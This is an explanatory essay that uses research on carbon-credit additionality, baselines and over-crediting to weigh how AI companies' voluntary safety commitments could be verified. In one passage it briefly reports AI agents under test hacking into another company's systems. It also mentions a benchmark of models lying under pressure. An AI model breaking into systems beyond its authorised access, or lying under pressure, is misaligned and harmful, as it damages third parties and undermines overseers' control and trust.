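# What audits of carbon offsets and net-zero pledges teach about verifying AI companies' safety commitments

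## Carbon offsets, net-zero pledges and AI safety commitments: how each works

A carbon credit, or offset, is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. A company that buys the certificate can count it against its own emissions. A net-zero pledge is a promise to cut emissions and balance the rest with removals by a stated year. Most of this activity is voluntary, and for two decades researchers have compared the promises with the results. AI companies now make voluntary promises about how they will test, secure, release or halt their models. Outsiders have to judge these safety commitments from incomplete evidence, a problem climate researchers have worked on for much longer.

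The comparison between carbon credits and AI safety commitments has a large limit. A credit is a tradable quantity that permits emissions elsewhere, while a safety commitment is a promise about how a company will behave. That promise cannot be traded, and keeping it does not give the company a right to do harm elsewhere.

### The life of a carbon credit

Every carbon credit depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the project. Aldy and Halem (2024), in *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change*, give the example of a new wind farm. If its developer can show that a coal plant would otherwise have been built, the credits equal the carbon dioxide that plant would have emitted. This hypothetical coal plant is the baseline. The wind farm must also be additional, meaning that it would not have been built without the money from credits.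 If it would have been built anyway, the credits are what writers on air pollution in the 1980s called "paper tons", reductions that exist only in the records.

Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* on offsets describes a hypothetical purchase. A passenger in London buys a plane ticket and pays extra for tree planting in Kenya. The airline gets its credits from a wholesaler in Oslo, which buys them from a developer in Denver, which works with the Kenyan organisation that owns the site. A registry in Zurich issues the credits, and an auditor from Washington visits the site to check whether the project is running. The passenger sees only the airline's claim to be net-zero.

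The paperwork starts with a methodology, the rulebook for one type of project, which fixes how to draw the baseline and count the tonnes. The largest body that approves such rulebooks is Verra, a nonprofit in Washington. Its projects supplied 64% of the credits that buyers used in 2024, according to Ostfeld (2025), in *Offsetting Accountability*, a paper for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. Verra's *Develop a VCS Project* sets out the steps that follow:

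1. The developer picks a methodology, or proposes one if none fits, and posts a draft project description for thirty days of public comment.
2. An auditor from Verra's approved list checks the design against the rules (validation), and the developer applies to register the project.
3. The developer runs the project, measures the result over a set period and writes a monitoring report, which an auditor checks (verification).
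4. Verra's staff review the file and issue one credit per approved tonne into the developer's account.

The same auditor may do both checks, as Ostfeld points out. After issue, the credit can change owners several times until someone retires it, which takes it permanently out of circulation. Retirement entitles the last owner to make a public claim.

Money moves the other way, from the buyer back towards the project. The developer hires and pays the auditor, and also pays the registry. Under its fee schedule of 27 July, Verra (2026) charges developers $1,500 to list a project, $3,750 to review its registration, $2,500 for each verification review, and $0.23 for each tonne they claim. Auditors pay Verra at least $5,000 a year to stay on its approved list, and whoever retires a credit pays $0.02.

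A project that claims 100,000 tonnes in its first period pays $23,000 for the levy and $9,250 in other charges, including one for a registry account. Credits sold for an average of $6.10 in 2025, according to Sylvera, a firm that rates them. At that price, the final buyers would pay about $610,000 for the batch, and Verra's share would be roughly 5% of that.

Everyone who handles the credit before the buyer therefore earns more when there are more credits. Ostfeld calculates that issuance fees made up nearly 80% of Verra's revenue in 2023, about $23 million, and argues that this gives Verra a clear incentive to approve more credits. Under the current fee schedule, however, Verra charges the fee on the tonnes claimed, so if its reviewers cut a claim of 100,000 tonnes to 50,000, the total bill stays at $23,000. The developer may still take its next project to a registry with more generous rules.

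The carbon credit market is small for the attention it gets. Sylvera estimates that 168 million credits were retired in 2025, 4.5% fewer than the year before, and that spending on them was $1.04 billion. By contrast, issuance rose 8%, according to the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026).

### What a net-zero pledge contains

A net-zero pledge sets a target year, usually 2050 or sooner. Its value depends on its terms, starting with which emissions it covers. Company accounts divide emissions into scope 1 (from the company's own chimneys and vehicles), scope 2 (from the electricity and heat it buys) and scope 3 (from its suppliers and from customers using its products). Most of an oil company's or carmaker's emissions are in scope 3, so a pledge that covers only scopes 1 and 2 leaves most of them out.

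Aldy and Halem explain that an entity at net zero needs offsets at least equal to its residual emissions, the ones it has not cut. A company that emits a million tonnes a year could cut 90% and buy removals for the last 100,000 tonnes, or it could cut nothing and buy a million credits, which would cost about $6 million a year at the 2025 average price. Without a rule on the use of credits, it could call itself net-zero either way.

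The best-known rulebook for net-zero pledges comes from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that checks corporate targets and has more than 11,000 participating companies. Under the new version, published in June 2026, credits bought on the way to net zero may complement a company's own cuts but not replace them (SBTi, 2026). Residual emissions in the net-zero year should be 10% or less of the company's total, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, adds that removals must match those emissions in full from that year on.

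In other respects, the new version requires less than its name suggests. Companies must set near-term targets, but the net-zero target is optional. As Watson (2026) explains in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, Scope 3 targets are mandatory only for larger companies, mostly those in richer countries, and companies pursue all targets on a "best-efforts basis". A company that misses a target can stay in the scheme if it used the means it had and reported the obstacles it faced.

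How complete are pledges in practice? Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, looked at 1,987 of the world's largest listed companies and found net-zero targets at 1,245 of them. They then asked eight things of each target:

- Has the company formally adopted it?
- Does it fall due by 2050?
- Is there an interim target?
- Is there a published plan for both?
- Does the company report progress every year?
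- Does it say how, and on what conditions, it will use credits?
- Does the target cover all greenhouse gases?
- Does it cover all three scopes?

Ninety companies, or 7%, passed all eight questions. Companies did fairly well on procedure, such as interim targets and annual reports, but badly on substance, especially scope 3 emissions and carbon credits. The questions cover only the pledge as written, so a company could pass all of them and still emit more each year.

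### What AI companies have promised

The first large set of AI commitments came from the White House. In July 2023 seven companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, which makes sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight promises. The companies would:

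1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated content;
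6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

In July the promises applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company trailing the leaders might never build a model that qualified. In September the wording changed to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

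Much of the text is vague. One commitment is to "empowering trust and safety teams", and nobody can say when a team has been empowered. The promise to reward outside reports was also vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a reward scheme that excluded many problems with the models arguably complied. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight promises into thirty yes-or-no questions before they could score the companies. They also found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the promises, and that only the sixth required the companies to publish anything. The White House Accord of September 2026, a later voluntary text, adds outside auditors.

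The White House text lists good practices, but in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, each company agreed to write its own policy. The policy must cover how the company will assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk becomes intolerable and what the company will do to stay below it. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks under the threshold.

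Such a policy is called a safety framework. Anthropic already had one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other companies published theirs around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an update from Google DeepMind. The names differ, but the core of each is a set of if-then rules that link capability thresholds to safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, a rule might require the company to guard the weights more closely and add filters against misuse, and not to release the model until both are in place.

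An AI company's safety framework is a conditional commitment, which makes it harder to check than one with a fixed date. A net-zero pledge for 2040 comes due in 2040 regardless of what the company wants, but a promise to hold back a dangerous model applies only once a test shows the model is dangerous, and the company usually designs, runs and interprets that test. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would keep its promise.

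### The common structure, and where it breaks

All three kinds of promise have the same working parts.

| | Carbon credit | Net-zero pledge | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | One tonne avoided or removed | Cut emissions, balance the rest by a set year | Test, secure, release or halt models in a stated way |
| **Reference case** | Emissions expected without the project | The company's emissions in a base year | Seldom stated; in principle, conduct without the promise |
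| **Measurement** | Developer's monitoring report | Company's emissions accounts | Company's own tests and publications |
| **Verifier** | Auditor the developer pays, then the registry | Target checker such as SBTi; sometimes an auditor for the data | None in the 2023 commitments |
| **Audience** | Buyers and their customers | Investors, customers, staff | Governments, customers, the public |
| **Penalty** | Registry can cancel credits and seek compensation | Mostly loss of reputation | Mostly loss of reputation; possibly a lawsuit |

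Penalties are weak in all three systems, even for carbon credits. Ostfeld reports that when Verra cancelled excess credits from Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, in September 2025, it asked for compensation for 15 million of them but left unchanged those that buyers had already retired. The companies that had used the retired credits did not have to replace them.

A false carbon credit can do damage directly because it permits an emission. If an airline emits a tonne that it would otherwise have cut, and covers it with a credit for a tonne that nobody saved, emissions are a tonne higher than they would have been without the credit. An empty safety commitment does harm indirectly, through the people who believe it, such as a legislator who puts off a bill. Wang and colleagues warn of this risk when they write that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company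 that has changed nothing.

Carbon savings are also measured in tonnes, which can be added together. A researcher can estimate how many tonnes a project saved, divide by the number credited, and compare the result for a project in Kenya with one in Brazil. There is no such unit for red-teaming or the security of model weights, and what companies would have done without their commitments is mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did under each commitment, partly so that the public can learn whether the companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

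### Why rely on voluntary promises at all

One reason to use voluntary commitments is speed. The White House got seven AI companies to sign in July 2023 without a vote in Congress. Companies can also try different ways of meeting the same goal, and can follow one practice across countries with different laws. Wildeford adds that rules written in advance often go wrong, and cites the environmental reviews under a 1970 US law that have delayed clean-energy projects for years. On this view, voluntary commitments are a way to test practices before making them law. Airlines first adopted safety practices through their own associations, and regulators made them binding once they had proved workable.

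Wildeford's argument about the courts is less familiar and perhaps stronger, because it doesn't depend on a new statute. When judges decide whether a company was negligent, they look at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a given danger, one that skips the test may have to justify that in court after an accident, even if it never signed a commitment.

However, a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, and competition gives it a reason to. Developers might all prefer that everyone test carefully, yet each gains by releasing before the others. Wildeford also doubts that there is time for voluntary practices to gradually become law. Aviation had decades to make that change and could learn from its crashes. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam failed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but an AI catastrophe on the scale that some researchers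 fear might leave no chance to pass laws afterward.

The climate record is mixed on whether voluntary commitments work as a trial for later law. Aldy and Halem describe how American companies in the 1990s and 2000s cut emissions voluntarily in part because they expected regulation and hoped to get credit under it. California's 2006 climate law required regulators to give appropriate credit for early voluntary reductions. But the bill for a national carbon market failed in 2010, and companies revised their expectations of demand for offsets. The White House AI commitments are similarly tied to future law, since the signatories agreed to follow them until regulation on the same issues took effect. If companies stop expecting that regulation, they lose one of their reasons for keeping the commitments.

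## Additionality: would the measure have been taken without the pledge?

A carbon credit makes up for an emission only if the project behind it needed the money. Most of what researchers know about testing for this comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It let rich countries meet part of their climate targets by paying for projects in poorer ones, and it became the world's largest offset programme. The CDM no longer accepts applications, but Verra has drafted an additionality tool for its own projects that builds on the CDM's tests.

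### How offset schemes test for additionality

The UN climate secretariat's (UNFCCC) *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* has four steps. The developer lists the legal alternatives to the project, shows that the project would not be profitable without credits or faces some barrier, and checks whether similar projects are already common. Verra's draft keeps a separate check that no law already requires the project.

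*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, reports that more than three-quarters of CDM projects relied on investment analysis. In this analysis, the developer estimates the project's internal rate of return (roughly the yearly return on the money invested) and compares it with a benchmark. The project passes if its return without credits is below the benchmark.

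A small change in a forecast can decide whether a project passes the additionality test. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million, sells $12 million of electricity a year for twenty years and spends $1.5 million a year on upkeep. Its return is 8.4%. That is above a benchmark of 8%, so the farm would be profitable enough without credits and fails the test. If the developer forecasts 10% less electricity, the return drops to 6.8% and the project passes. An auditor can check the arithmetic but can't easily find out which forecast the developer believes.

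Cames and colleagues found signs that wind developers in China chose their figures to pass the additionality test. There, 99% of wind projects used the same benchmark return of 8%. Most reported a return of 6–7% without credits and 8–10% with them. Very few were just under 8% and many were just over it. This could be innocent if developers never submitted the projects that fell short. But about 70 projects with low starting returns reached 8% only because their developers assumed credit prices as high as €17, when the median assumption was €10. Some developers also reported preparing one analysis for the Clean Development Mechanism and another for their lenders.

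A developer could instead claim that a non-financial barrier, such as an unfamiliar technology, stood in the project's way. Every investment faces barriers, though, and early applicants did not have to prove that theirs would have stopped the project. Before 2010, about 24% of CDM projects relied on barriers alone to show additionality. Then the CDM's board told developers to put a price on any barrier that money could remove and include it in the investment analysis, and the share fell to 1–2%.

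Developers have a lot of say over which plants count as comparable in the common-practice test, even though its numerical thresholds make it look objective. A project fails if more than three comparable plants already use its technology and they make up more than 20% of all comparable plants. In a sample of 30 projects, Cames and colleagues found 24 whose developers had compared them only with plants in one province or other part of the country. The test also left other CDM projects out of the count, so if every new wind farm in a country enrolled, wind power could never become common practice there, even with more than half the market.

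Checking that no law requires the project is harder than it sounds, because a law has little effect where nobody enforces it. A developer who knows the local inspectors can argue that a rule isn't enforced, and an auditor from abroad will struggle to show otherwise. Governments also have a reason to delay laws requiring these projects, because a practice can stop earning credits once it is compulsory.

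Finally, CDM rules called for evidence that developers had considered credits when they decided to build. In the early years, only 36% of the projects that sought credits retroactively supplied any such evidence, and some developers reportedly backdated their documents. From August 2008, developers had to notify the authorities within 180 days of starting a project. This dealt with the backdating, but Cames and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't need the money can also send a notice.

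### Why projects that need no help enrol first

Developers also choose whether to apply, and those who need no help can accept the lowest price. Suppose there are a hundred possible wind farms, each of which would save 10,000 tonnes a year, and the paperwork costs every developer the equivalent of $1 a tonne.

| Wind farms | Subsidy needed per tonne | Lowest credit price the developer will accept |
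|---|---|---|
| 40 that developers would build anyway | $0 | $1 |
| 30 that fall slightly short of a profit | $2 | $3 |
| 30 that fall far short of a profit | $6 | $7 |

At a price of $2, only the forty farms that need no help enrol, and none of their 400,000 credits are real. At $5, seventy farms enrol and 43% of the credits are real. At $8, every farm enrols and the share rises to 60%. A buyer who looks for the cheapest credits therefore gets the worst ones. Screening only partly fixes this. Suppose an auditor at the $5 price rejects half of the farms that need no help and none of the farms that do. Twenty farms that need no help still get through alongside thirty that do, so only 60% of the credits are real.

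This is adverse selection, which *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) names as one cause of over-crediting. It can direct credits to firms whose emissions are rising. In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), the economists Chen, Ryan and Xu summarise their study of Chinese manufacturers that sold credits through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The firms had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years, compared with 25% at firms whose proposed projects were rejected. Using a model, the economists estimate that 70% of the rise came from selection, because firms that were about to grow were more likely to apply and to win approval. The other 30% came from firms using their more efficient equipment to produce more.

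### Wind farms in India

It is hard to prove that a particular project would have happened anyway. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this without estimating profits. For each wind farm in India with CDM credits, they looked for a worse one built without credits. If a small farm at a poor site was worth building without credits, a bigger farm at a better site must have been too.

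A farm counted as better if it was at least as large, at least as windy and at least as close to a grid connection. Both farms had to be from the same year and in the same state, because states set the price of wind power. For example, in 2011 a developer finished a 91.8-megawatt farm with CDM support at Jangi, in Gujarat. Another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without CDM support ten miles away that same year. The smaller farm's expected output per megawatt was about 5% lower, and it was three miles farther from the nearest substation.

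The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had CDM registration. For 257 of these, or 54%, Calel and colleagues found a worse farm that went ahead without credits. Those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits, about 27 million tonnes. These figures are minimums, because the lack of a worse farm for comparison doesn't show that the other 219 were additional.

Calel and colleagues then simulated a lottery that handed out the same number of registrations at random. In 996 of 1,000 draws, the lottery gave fewer credits than the CDM did to farms that plainly did not need them. Calel and colleagues suggest the problem started with the Indian authority that approved projects first. It favoured large, well-sited farms because they did more for the country's development, and it accepted developers' own claims about additionality. The CDM's board approved over 95% of the requests that reached it,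 at a peak rate of nearly fifteen per working day.

Credited farms may have had costs that the data do not show, but one check provides evidence against this. About 200 approved projects could not be matched to any finished farm, and many were probably never built. If size, wind and distance predicted profit poorly, many of those projects should have looked clearly profitable, but only 6.8% did. Other checks weakened the study's results. When Calel and colleagues assumed that credited farms were 20% more remote and 20% less windy than estimated, the total fell to about 17 million tonnes and the CDM did slightly better than the lottery. The evidence that many credits went to farms that would have been built anyway is therefore stronger than the evidence that a lottery would have done better.

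The method also needs projects outside the scheme. Calel and colleagues considered studying China as well, but could not find any wind projects there without CDM support.

### Safety work that AI companies would do anyway

Much safety work pays for itself. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers sells better, and a company that guards its model weights protects its most valuable trade secret. An auditor applying an investment test to AI would check whether commercial reasons alone were enough to justify the measure.

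In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore train a more capable model and report the higher scores as progress on safety without having done any extra safety work. Results on tests of social bias tracked capability much less, and more capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge.

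Those models are now long out of date, and researchers have since designed tests that avoid the problem. Ren and another group of colleagues released one called MASK in 2025. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In that test, larger models got more facts right but were no more honest.

An improvement closely linked to capability can still be valuable. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous answers about medicines, patients are safer whatever the reason. But the company can't use the improvement as evidence of extra effort.

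The barrier test works poorly for AI companies, because outsiders see even less of their costs than an auditor sees of a wind farm's. A visible sacrifice is better evidence of additionality. A company that postpones a launch to finish its tests gives up revenue, whereas publishing a policy costs it little. As with wind farms, there is adverse selection, because the cheaper a pledge is to keep, the more it will attract companies that already comply.

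Companies had already begun some of what they promised the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March of that year, describes how more than fifty outside experts adversarially tested the model before its release. Anthropic's safety framework predates the Seoul promises by eight months. The common-practice test needs a group of similar companies that made no promise, but most of the leading American developers signed, and the remaining companies differ from them in size, country and product. Calel and colleagues had the same problem with China.

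### What the law now requires

In 2023, few of the promised measures were required by law in the United States. Since then, California has passed SB 53, New York has passed the RAISE Act, and the EU has issued a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under its AI Act. Illinois also has a law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

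| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, published July 2025; the Commission's power to enforce the underlying duties dates from August 2026 |
| **Strictest duties fall on** | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
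| **Safety framework** | Publish it and follow it | Publish it | Follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| **Reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **False statements** | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless reasonable and made in good faith | The attorney general can sue over them | The AI Act allows fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
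| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York is still preparing to enforce its law. It opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Outside researchers will learn less from the law than they might hope, because the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

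Since January 2026, the largest developers have been legally required to publish a safety framework, but they still largely decide what goes into it. SB 53 does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer holds it back, so a company that sets a strict limit is doing more than the law requires. Once the limit is in the framework, California requires the company to keep to it. The rule on false statements also makes it legally risky to lie about whether the company kept its promises. One drawback is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less.

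The EU code is harder to classify. A company may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Signing is therefore weak evidence of extra effort, because the Act requires much of the work either way.

The state laws also leave gaps. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company's systems. In November, California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the suit, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, some safeguards against such break-ins that may seem to go beyond the legal minimum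 will turn out to have been legally required all along.

A measure can be additional in 2023 and compulsory three years later, so any judgement about whether it is additional needs a date. The CDM handled this poorly because it let developers renew a project's crediting period every seven years, for up to 21 years in all, without requiring a new check that the project was still additional.

### Has a pledge changed what a company does?

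No published study seems to compare AI companies' conduct before and after a pledge, or to compare signatories with similar non-signatories. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once, using evidence up to the end of 2024. Their automated search covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so work that predated the pledge could earn a point. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but they may have signed early because they were already doing more.

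The best circumstantial evidence that the pledge had an effect is the timing of the companies' safety frameworks. In Seoul the companies agreed to publish them by the Paris summit, and several did so around then. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the pledge, or the publicity around the summit, probably influenced when they published. But we can infer little from this about whether the pledge led any company to run a test or delay a launch.

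The Indian study suggests one way to judge additionality. If a small developer with little money and no pledge runs a certain test before release, a rich signatory would probably have run it without the pledge too. This comparison is less reliable than the one between wind farms, since the small developer may care more about safety. An easier approach would be for each company to publish a list of its existing safety measures before it signs.

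### Why conduct and the effect of a pledge need separate scores

For many purposes, additionality doesn't matter. A filter that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen protects people whether the company installed it because of a pledge, a law or a fear of bad publicity. A hospital choosing between two models should ask what the developers do, and can ignore why. Additionality matters for a carbon credit because the credit permits an emission somewhere else.

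Additionality matters for a safety pledge once the company gets something in return. Suppose a legislator drops a bill because five companies have promised to test their models. If they were already testing, the legislator gave up the bill for nothing. If the bill would have required more than the pledge does, the public is worse off than if nobody had promised anything. In that case, the right comparison is with the bill the pledge displaced.

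Strictly requiring additionality has drawbacks. A company that built a thorough testing programme years ago would get no credit for promising to continue it, while one that did nothing until the pledge would look good. Companies might even delay new safeguards until they had a pledge to attach them to. A pledge may also change nothing when it is signed but keep a company testing three years later, when competitors are cutting corners.

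Scoring conduct and effect separately resolves both concerns. Suppose a reviewer rates companies' testing from 0 to 10. Company A scored 8 before the pledge and scores 8 now. Company B rose from 1 to 5, while similar companies that signed nothing rose from 1 to 4. On conduct, A gets 8 and B gets 5, so a customer should prefer A. On the effect of the pledge, A shows no effect so far, and B gets about 1, because similar companies gained three points without signing. A government that wants to know whether pledges work should look at the effect scores. Averaging the conduct and effect scores would help neither of them.

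We don't know whether most AI pledges have changed what companies do, but that doesn't mean they have had no effect. The companies hold records of what they tested, when they decided to test it and what it cost, which could settle the question. A company that wants lighter regulation in exchange for its pledge should have to produce those records.

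## Baselines and over-crediting: how a benefit comes to be overstated

A project can pass every test of additionality and still earn far too many credits if its savings are overestimated. Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest would release 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide without protection. With the project it releases 7,000 tonnes, so the registry issues 3,000 credits. Researchers look at similar forests that had no project and find that these released 7,500 tonnes. On that evidence, the project saved only 500 tonnes, and the other 2,500 credits represent no reduction in emissions.

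Probst and colleagues call the real share of the credits the offset achievement ratio. They calculate it as

ratio = A × (B − P − L) ÷ C

B is what emissions would have been without the project, P is the project's emissions, L is leakage (emissions the project pushed elsewhere) and C is the number of credits. A ranges from 0, for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, to 1, for one that needed the money from credits. If the forest project needed that money and caused no leakage, its ratio is (7,500 − 7,000) ÷ 3,000, or 17%. If loggers moved next door and released 200 tonnes there, the ratio drops to 10%.

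The developer's baseline in this example was only a third too high, but the credits were six times too high. A saving is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in the baseline can be several times the size of the saving.

### How many credits were real

Probst and colleagues searched for studies that compared credited projects with a credible control, such as similar land or households outside the scheme. They found 14 such studies, covering 2,346 credited projects, among about 65,000 search results. They used another 51 studies, of similar work that earned no credits, only to help explain the results.

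The project types that could be assessed had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued by the main schemes. An estimated 812 million of these did not represent real reductions, leaving about 16% that did.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Evidence behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% | Two studies, five projects (both gases together) |
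| Protecting forests from clearing | 25% | Three studies, 48 projects |
| Destroying waste SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment | 16% | The same two studies as for HFC-23 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Two studies, 52 projects |
| Wind power in China | 0% | One study, 1,494 credited projects |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | Two studies, 106 projects |

The two estimates of zero are uncertain. In both cases, the studies found no statistically significant effect, and Probst and colleagues counted that as zero, but the studies could have missed a small effect. The evidence on wind is also indirect, because the study compared the farms' financial viability. It found no significant sign that farms with credits were less viable than farms built without them.

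The sample has other limits. Researchers may have chosen to study the projects that looked most suspicious. The team found no suitable study of credited projects in industrial manufacturing, which accounts for about a quarter of all credits. Members of the team wrote some of the 14 studies. Most of the 14 left out leakage, and the ratio doesn't account for savings that a later fire reverses, so the true share could also be lower than 16%.

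The ratios are a poor guide to any single project. Two research groups evaluated the same 26 forest projects and put the real share at 10.5% and 18.5%. Their scores for individual projects were only moderately correlated, at 0.4.

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, reviewed the literature and found that the most widely used offset programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. Their review is only partly independent of Probst and colleagues, on whom it relies for its largest figures. Romm and colleagues conclude that better rules can't fix the problems with many of the most popular project types, and that buyers should concentrate on the few types that work, such as durable removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

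### Forests under less threat than the developers forecast

Forest protection projects, known in the market as REDD+, have had the closest scrutiny. Tang, Yang and colleagues evaluated 52 of them in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (2025). They compared forest loss in each project with loss in a weighted mix of unprotected areas that resembled it.

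Because some projects cover several sites, the study compared 66 units. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre that employs one of the study's authors, 21 units lost significantly less forest than their stand-ins and 11 lost more. In Colombia, the deforestation risk claimed for most projects was more than ten times the study's estimate. By the end of 2022, 48 of the projects had earned 228 million credits, of which about 35 million were probably real.

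In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations, including this one, of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, though for many the difference was within the margin of error. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, or about 4 times as much when nine very large issuers were excluded. A project can therefore slow deforestation even if most of the credits it sells represent no avoided deforestation.

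Under the older rules, a developer chose a "reference area", measured past deforestation there and used it to forecast deforestation in the project's own forest. The reference areas tended to be easier to reach, and loggers and farmers clear accessible forest first. The study measured remoteness by travel time to the nearest healthcare. For one project in Peru, the average was 14 hours from the reference area and more than 25 hours from the project's own forest.

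For 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues had enough data to split the excess by cause. The choice of reference area accounted for about 57% of it and the forecasting models for about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because the developers' own satellite maps showed less deforestation than the public ones, which lowered their claims. The split is rough because the sample is small and the forecasting share is whatever the other causes didn't explain.

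Developers could also choose among several approved rulebooks. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for four projects, one of these rulebooks would have given results close to the independent estimates.

Over-crediting can happen even when developers don't choose the baseline. In California's forest scheme, the state sets the baseline using the average amount of carbon per acre in a region, so an owner whose forest already holds more than that can earn credits without changing anything. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* recalculated the credits using more closely matched forests and found that 29% were excess, but this corrects only the average used for the baseline. The two studies behind the zero in the table tested whether owners had changed how they managed their forests, and found no significant overall change.

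### Verra's objections

In January 2023 the *Guardian* reported that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. The article drew on three studies, two of them led by the researcher Thales West. In a technical review of the article, Verra called those two "patently unreliable" and made several objections:

- They matched forests on physical features such as slope and distance from towns, but ignored local causes of deforestation such as farming practices and access to markets.
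- They probably compared the projects with forests that nobody was threatening to cut down.
- They used very few comparison areas, in some cases only one.
- Their satellite data were too coarse or measured the wrong thing.

Verra also complained that the journalists had compared results with developers' early forecasts and not with the credits it later issued.

Swinfield and colleagues used the figures behind the issued credits, which answers the complaint about forecasts. They also tested the objection about satellites. Inside the project areas, the public data they used showed deforestation of 0.26% a year, while the developers' maps showed 0.17%. They could not repeat the test in the reference areas because developers rarely publish deforestation rates for those areas.

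The objection about local causes is harder to answer, since nobody can measure every reason why people cut down trees. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) asked how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the over-crediting. Statisticians used the same approach in the debate over smoking and lung cancer, when sceptics suggested that a hidden genetic trait might cause both.

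The study had claims data for 23 projects, which together had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the study estimated. Five of them had claimed no more than the study supported. Accessibility was the strongest factor the study could measure. A hidden factor equally strong would explain the gap at five more projects, one twice as strong would bring the total to 15, and one three times as strong would bring it to 17.

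Verra's objection could therefore be right about some individual projects, but it is a weak explanation for the whole pattern. Nobody has identified a factor twice as strong as accessibility, and six projects would still have over-claimed even if there were a factor three times as strong.

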